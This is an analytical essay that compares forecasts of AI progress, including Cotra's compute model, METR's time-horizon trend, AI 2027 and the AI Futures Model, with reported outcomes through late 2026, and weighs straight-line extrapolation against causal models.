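The definition of human-level AI also makes Kurzweil's forecast hard to judge, and in 2029 his supporters and critics may both be able to say they were right. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, yet none of the six models that Epoch's staff tried on their own work met the standard for an employee.

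In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of her model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, even 2043 now looks late, although self-improvement has barely begun to have an effect. On its account, Cotra's thresholds fit AI's progress since 2020 rather well, but she forecast too little growth in computing power. She assumed that after 2025, cheaper hardware and higher spending would double the computing power used in the largest training run 0.9 times a year. That computing power had been doubling about twice a year until 2024, and even the supply of new AI chips, which has grown more slowly, doubles about 1.3 times a year.

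None of this refutes her forecast yet. She gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, so its arrival in the next few years would count against her model, but arrival in the 2040s would not. In Epoch's model, the chance was 10 per cent by 2025, which passed without transformative AI, and 57 per cent by 2030.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

In March 2025 METR's researchers published the first version of the time-horizon chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). They found that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, and extended this trend to predict that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

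That date is in 2030, but the line also implies a value for today. The best system of February 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and GPT-6 Astra came out 19 months later:

1 hour × 2^(19/7) ≈ 6.6 hours

GPT-6 Astra has a reported time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. The trend line does not reach 40 hours until March 2028, so progress is about 18 months ahead of it. If the recent doubling time of 3.6 months continues, models will reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027.

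Measurement error is unlikely to explain this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would shift early and late ones together. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks are longer than estimated and the true growth is even faster. Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks in November, so the comparison with 2025 is not exact.

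In January 2026 Cotra forecast the same kind of measure for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone would have given a little less than 20 hours. In March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably strong arguments for a much faster path, in which the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025 because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. The horizon did not reach eight hours by then. He estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

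A fourth forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes in September.

| Forecast | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month line, March 2025 | 6.6 hours in September 2026 | About 40 hours |
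| Fast path described by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Median of Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by December 2026 | About 40 hours in September |
| Horizon without written reasoning, 2026 | 7 minutes by 2028 | 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |

Three of the four forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. Wider surveys of forecasters found the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

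A burst of fast progress in a period as short as eighteen months would make nearly everyone's forecasts look too cautious. The results still cast doubt on the assumption that people who extend curves must be exaggerating, and the curves fitted to the longest records gave the slowest forecasts.

### AI 2027 and the model that followed it

The best-known forecast of the period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, based on trend extrapolations, war games and expert opinion. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence, far beyond any human, over the course of 2027.

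The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but that a later date was more likely than not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 at publication, and his co-authors' medians extended into the early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that alone will not show that the authors' probabilities were wrong.

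AI 2027 made many numerical predictions for 2025 and 2026, and its score depends on which ones a grader uses. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judged that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75. At 65 per cent, the events set in 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. A different way of averaging gave figures between 75 and 84 per cent.

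On another measure, AI progress is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the estimated doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI 2027 doesn't reach that speedup until five months later.

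Naam grades the scenario much more harshly. The tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time are more than a hundred times as long in the scenario as in internal data from OpenAI and Google, though much of the gap may come from requests that fail regardless of length.

The scenario's central claim is that AI will speed up AI research, so the estimate of 1.7 is the most relevant of these grades. It also has the weakest public evidence, because of Anthropic's redactions. The low end of METR's range would make the scenario look much less accurate.

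In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, a successor to its AI 2027 forecast. The model simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI's own contribution to research combine to produce progress. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than give up AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

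The milestone is not due yet, but if METR is right, the model was already badly wrong after three months. In August its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

Its builders responded by moving their dates earlier again. Eli Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. In January, Lifland's own median for roughly that kind of AI was 2035. A forecast that can move by about seven years in ten months should have very wide error bars.

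### Forecasts that the curve would bend

Forecasters who expect AI to slow down should meet the same standard. Jin and colleagues use the kind of curve that Modis favours, but they add several S-curves together:

total(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave of AI has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and speed wᵢ. The sum of the waves was fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

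| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 |

The curve fits much better than a plain exponential does. Jin and colleagues conclude from it that AI developed fastest around 2024, that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

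Their data stop in 2023 and their midpoint falls in the middle of 2024, which fits Sandberg's warning about S-curves fitted to early data. The forecast is also almost impossible to check so soon, because a logistic curve is nearly straight near its midpoint. On this curve, new systems should be appearing only about 8 per cent more slowly in December 2026 than at the peak. The predicted date for the end of the wave can't be checked until the 2030s.

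A count of systems is a poor measure of AI's development, because it gives a minor model the same weight as one that can do a week's work. The doubling time of the time horizon has shortened since 2024, so by that measure development was not fastest that year.

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon data and put its turning point in June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The longest horizon of any model was still only 3.6 hours that August, so the ceiling could hardly have been much above seven hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week leaves little doubt that the curve was wrong.

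Two forecasts of a slowdown have yet to be settled. *METR Time Horizons* reported early in 2026 that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November the rate was still about tenfold. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 people will broadly accept that language models are levelling off, and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against the second prediction, unless "meaningfully" means much more than a doubling of pace.

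### A straight line or a model of causes?

The AI Futures Model started a dispute about how to forecast the time horizon. In its first version, the horizon depended on effective compute, so a slowdown in spending on chips would also slow the horizon's growth. One critic replied that a straight line against calendar time would forecast better. The critic argued that forecasters should not adjust the line unless investment stopped altogether or AI sped up research enormously.

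The critic's main argument was an analogy with Moore's law. Someone in 1990 who predicted progress in chips from the industry's revenue and investment, instead of the date, would have made a poor forecast, because progress did not follow yearly spending closely. It followed total investment since the beginning much more closely, but the calendar still fitted slightly better, at least up to 2010. The critic guessed that some things get harder as a technology matures and others get easier, and that these effects usually nearly cancel out.

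Defenders of the model asked why a moderate change in investment should not bend the trend line if a huge one would break it. Another reader thought the analogy with chips was wrong because chips improve as manufacturers gain experience making them, whereas a larger training run directly produces a better model. On this view, the size of the inputs is the natural thing to plot.

An invented example shows how much the two methods differ. Suppose effective compute doubles three times a year, twice from more computing power and once from better methods, and this makes the horizon double at the same rate. The table shows when the horizon would reach a working year of 50 weeks if it started at one week in September 2026.

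| What changes | Straight line | Model of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| Computing power grows half as fast | August 2028 | July 2029 |
| AI doubles the pace of better methods | August 2028 | February 2028 |
| Both | August 2028 | August 2028 |

In the last row, the straight-line forecast is correct even though both causes of the trend have changed, because the changes cancel out, which is what the critic had in mind. They cancel only if they are about the same size and happen at about the same time, and a forecaster who looks only at the line can't know whether that will happen.

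The differences in the table are under a year either way. A bigger disagreement is over whether each doubling gets easier, and here a causal model can do worse than a trend line. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing the one that controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

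Whether doublings speed up or slow down affects the forecast date much more for distant thresholds than for near ones. With a starting doubling time of four months, the horizon grows from a week to a hundred working years by October 2030 if every doubling takes equally long. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the date is February 2029, and if each takes 10 per cent more, it is February 2034. For a horizon of one working year, the same three assumptions give dates between March 2028 and January 2029. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need.

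The simpler model in METR's note has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see why a forecast changes, but does not make the forecast right. The AI Futures Model's builders accepted much of the criticism. By August 2026 they gave most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They chose it because there is less uncertainty about the level an automated coder would reach on that measure.

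In November the two methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends without allowing for further speed-up from AI, and most of the trends led to a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also ran the full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate for November, which gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they required the histories to match a slower speed-up in May as well. Filtering the histories is a sensible way to use a model that has just failed, but the result is only as reliable as METR's estimate.

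Neither method has proved more accurate so far. The seven-month line and the AI Futures Model both predicted slower progress than occurred. The most accurate forecasts came from lines fitted only to recent systems, but dropping the older data requires a reason to think that something changed. *METR Time Horizons* gave a causal reason, the growth of reinforcement learning.

Forecasters have the most reason to model the causes of a trend when they know an input is about to change, as in 1975, when Moore correctly predicted slower growth. AI may now be in a similar position, because chip supply is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs did, and AI is doing more of the research.

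### When one driver runs out

Extrapolations have often succeeded even though the reason people gave for them stopped being true. For example, transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended. People who trust extrapolation argue that the incentive to make progress remains when one driver reaches its limit, so engineers try alternatives. In their view, critics are usually right that a particular driver is approaching its limit, but overestimate the obstacles because they cannot foresee those alternatives.

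Recent AI only partly fits this pattern. Todd's 2025 forecast relied on four drivers: training larger models on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. Todd finds that all four have kept working. Developers added the newer drivers while training larger models on more data was still producing gains, which may be why progress sped up.

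The longer history of AI is less encouraging, because the gaps between S-curves can be long. Jin and colleagues found S-curves with midpoints 36 and 31 years apart, and AI research went through long periods of low funding and expectations in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. A forecaster in 1970 who expected steady progress would have waited a long time for it. Defenders of trend-based forecasts reply that the bad periods are hard to find on a chart of how well computers play chess, so some measures kept rising while funding and enthusiasm fell. Jin and colleagues are themselves close to the optimists, since they expect a new breakthrough before the present wave ends.

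That reply lets defenders choose the measure in hindsight. For instance, when the horsepower of liners stopped growing, the speed of crossing the Atlantic rose sharply as passengers moved to jets, and then it levelled off too. Doubting the trend in world population always looked like a mistake until the growth rate began to fall in the late 1960s. People remember the trends that continued after their causes changed because those are the ones still being plotted.

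When one driver of a trend runs out, another probably tends to replace it if many people are paid to improve the same thing and have several untried ways to do it. To estimate how strong this tendency is, someone would have to list the drivers that experts said were running out, choose in advance how to measure each trend, and count how often the trend continued anyway.

AI may soon provide one such case. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of developers' computing power, so it could grow much faster than the total. A developer that raises the share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent gets a fiftyfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, on top of any growth in the total, but can do so only once. If that boost ends in 2027 and the time horizon still grows tenfold a year, another driver will have replaced one that was named in advance.
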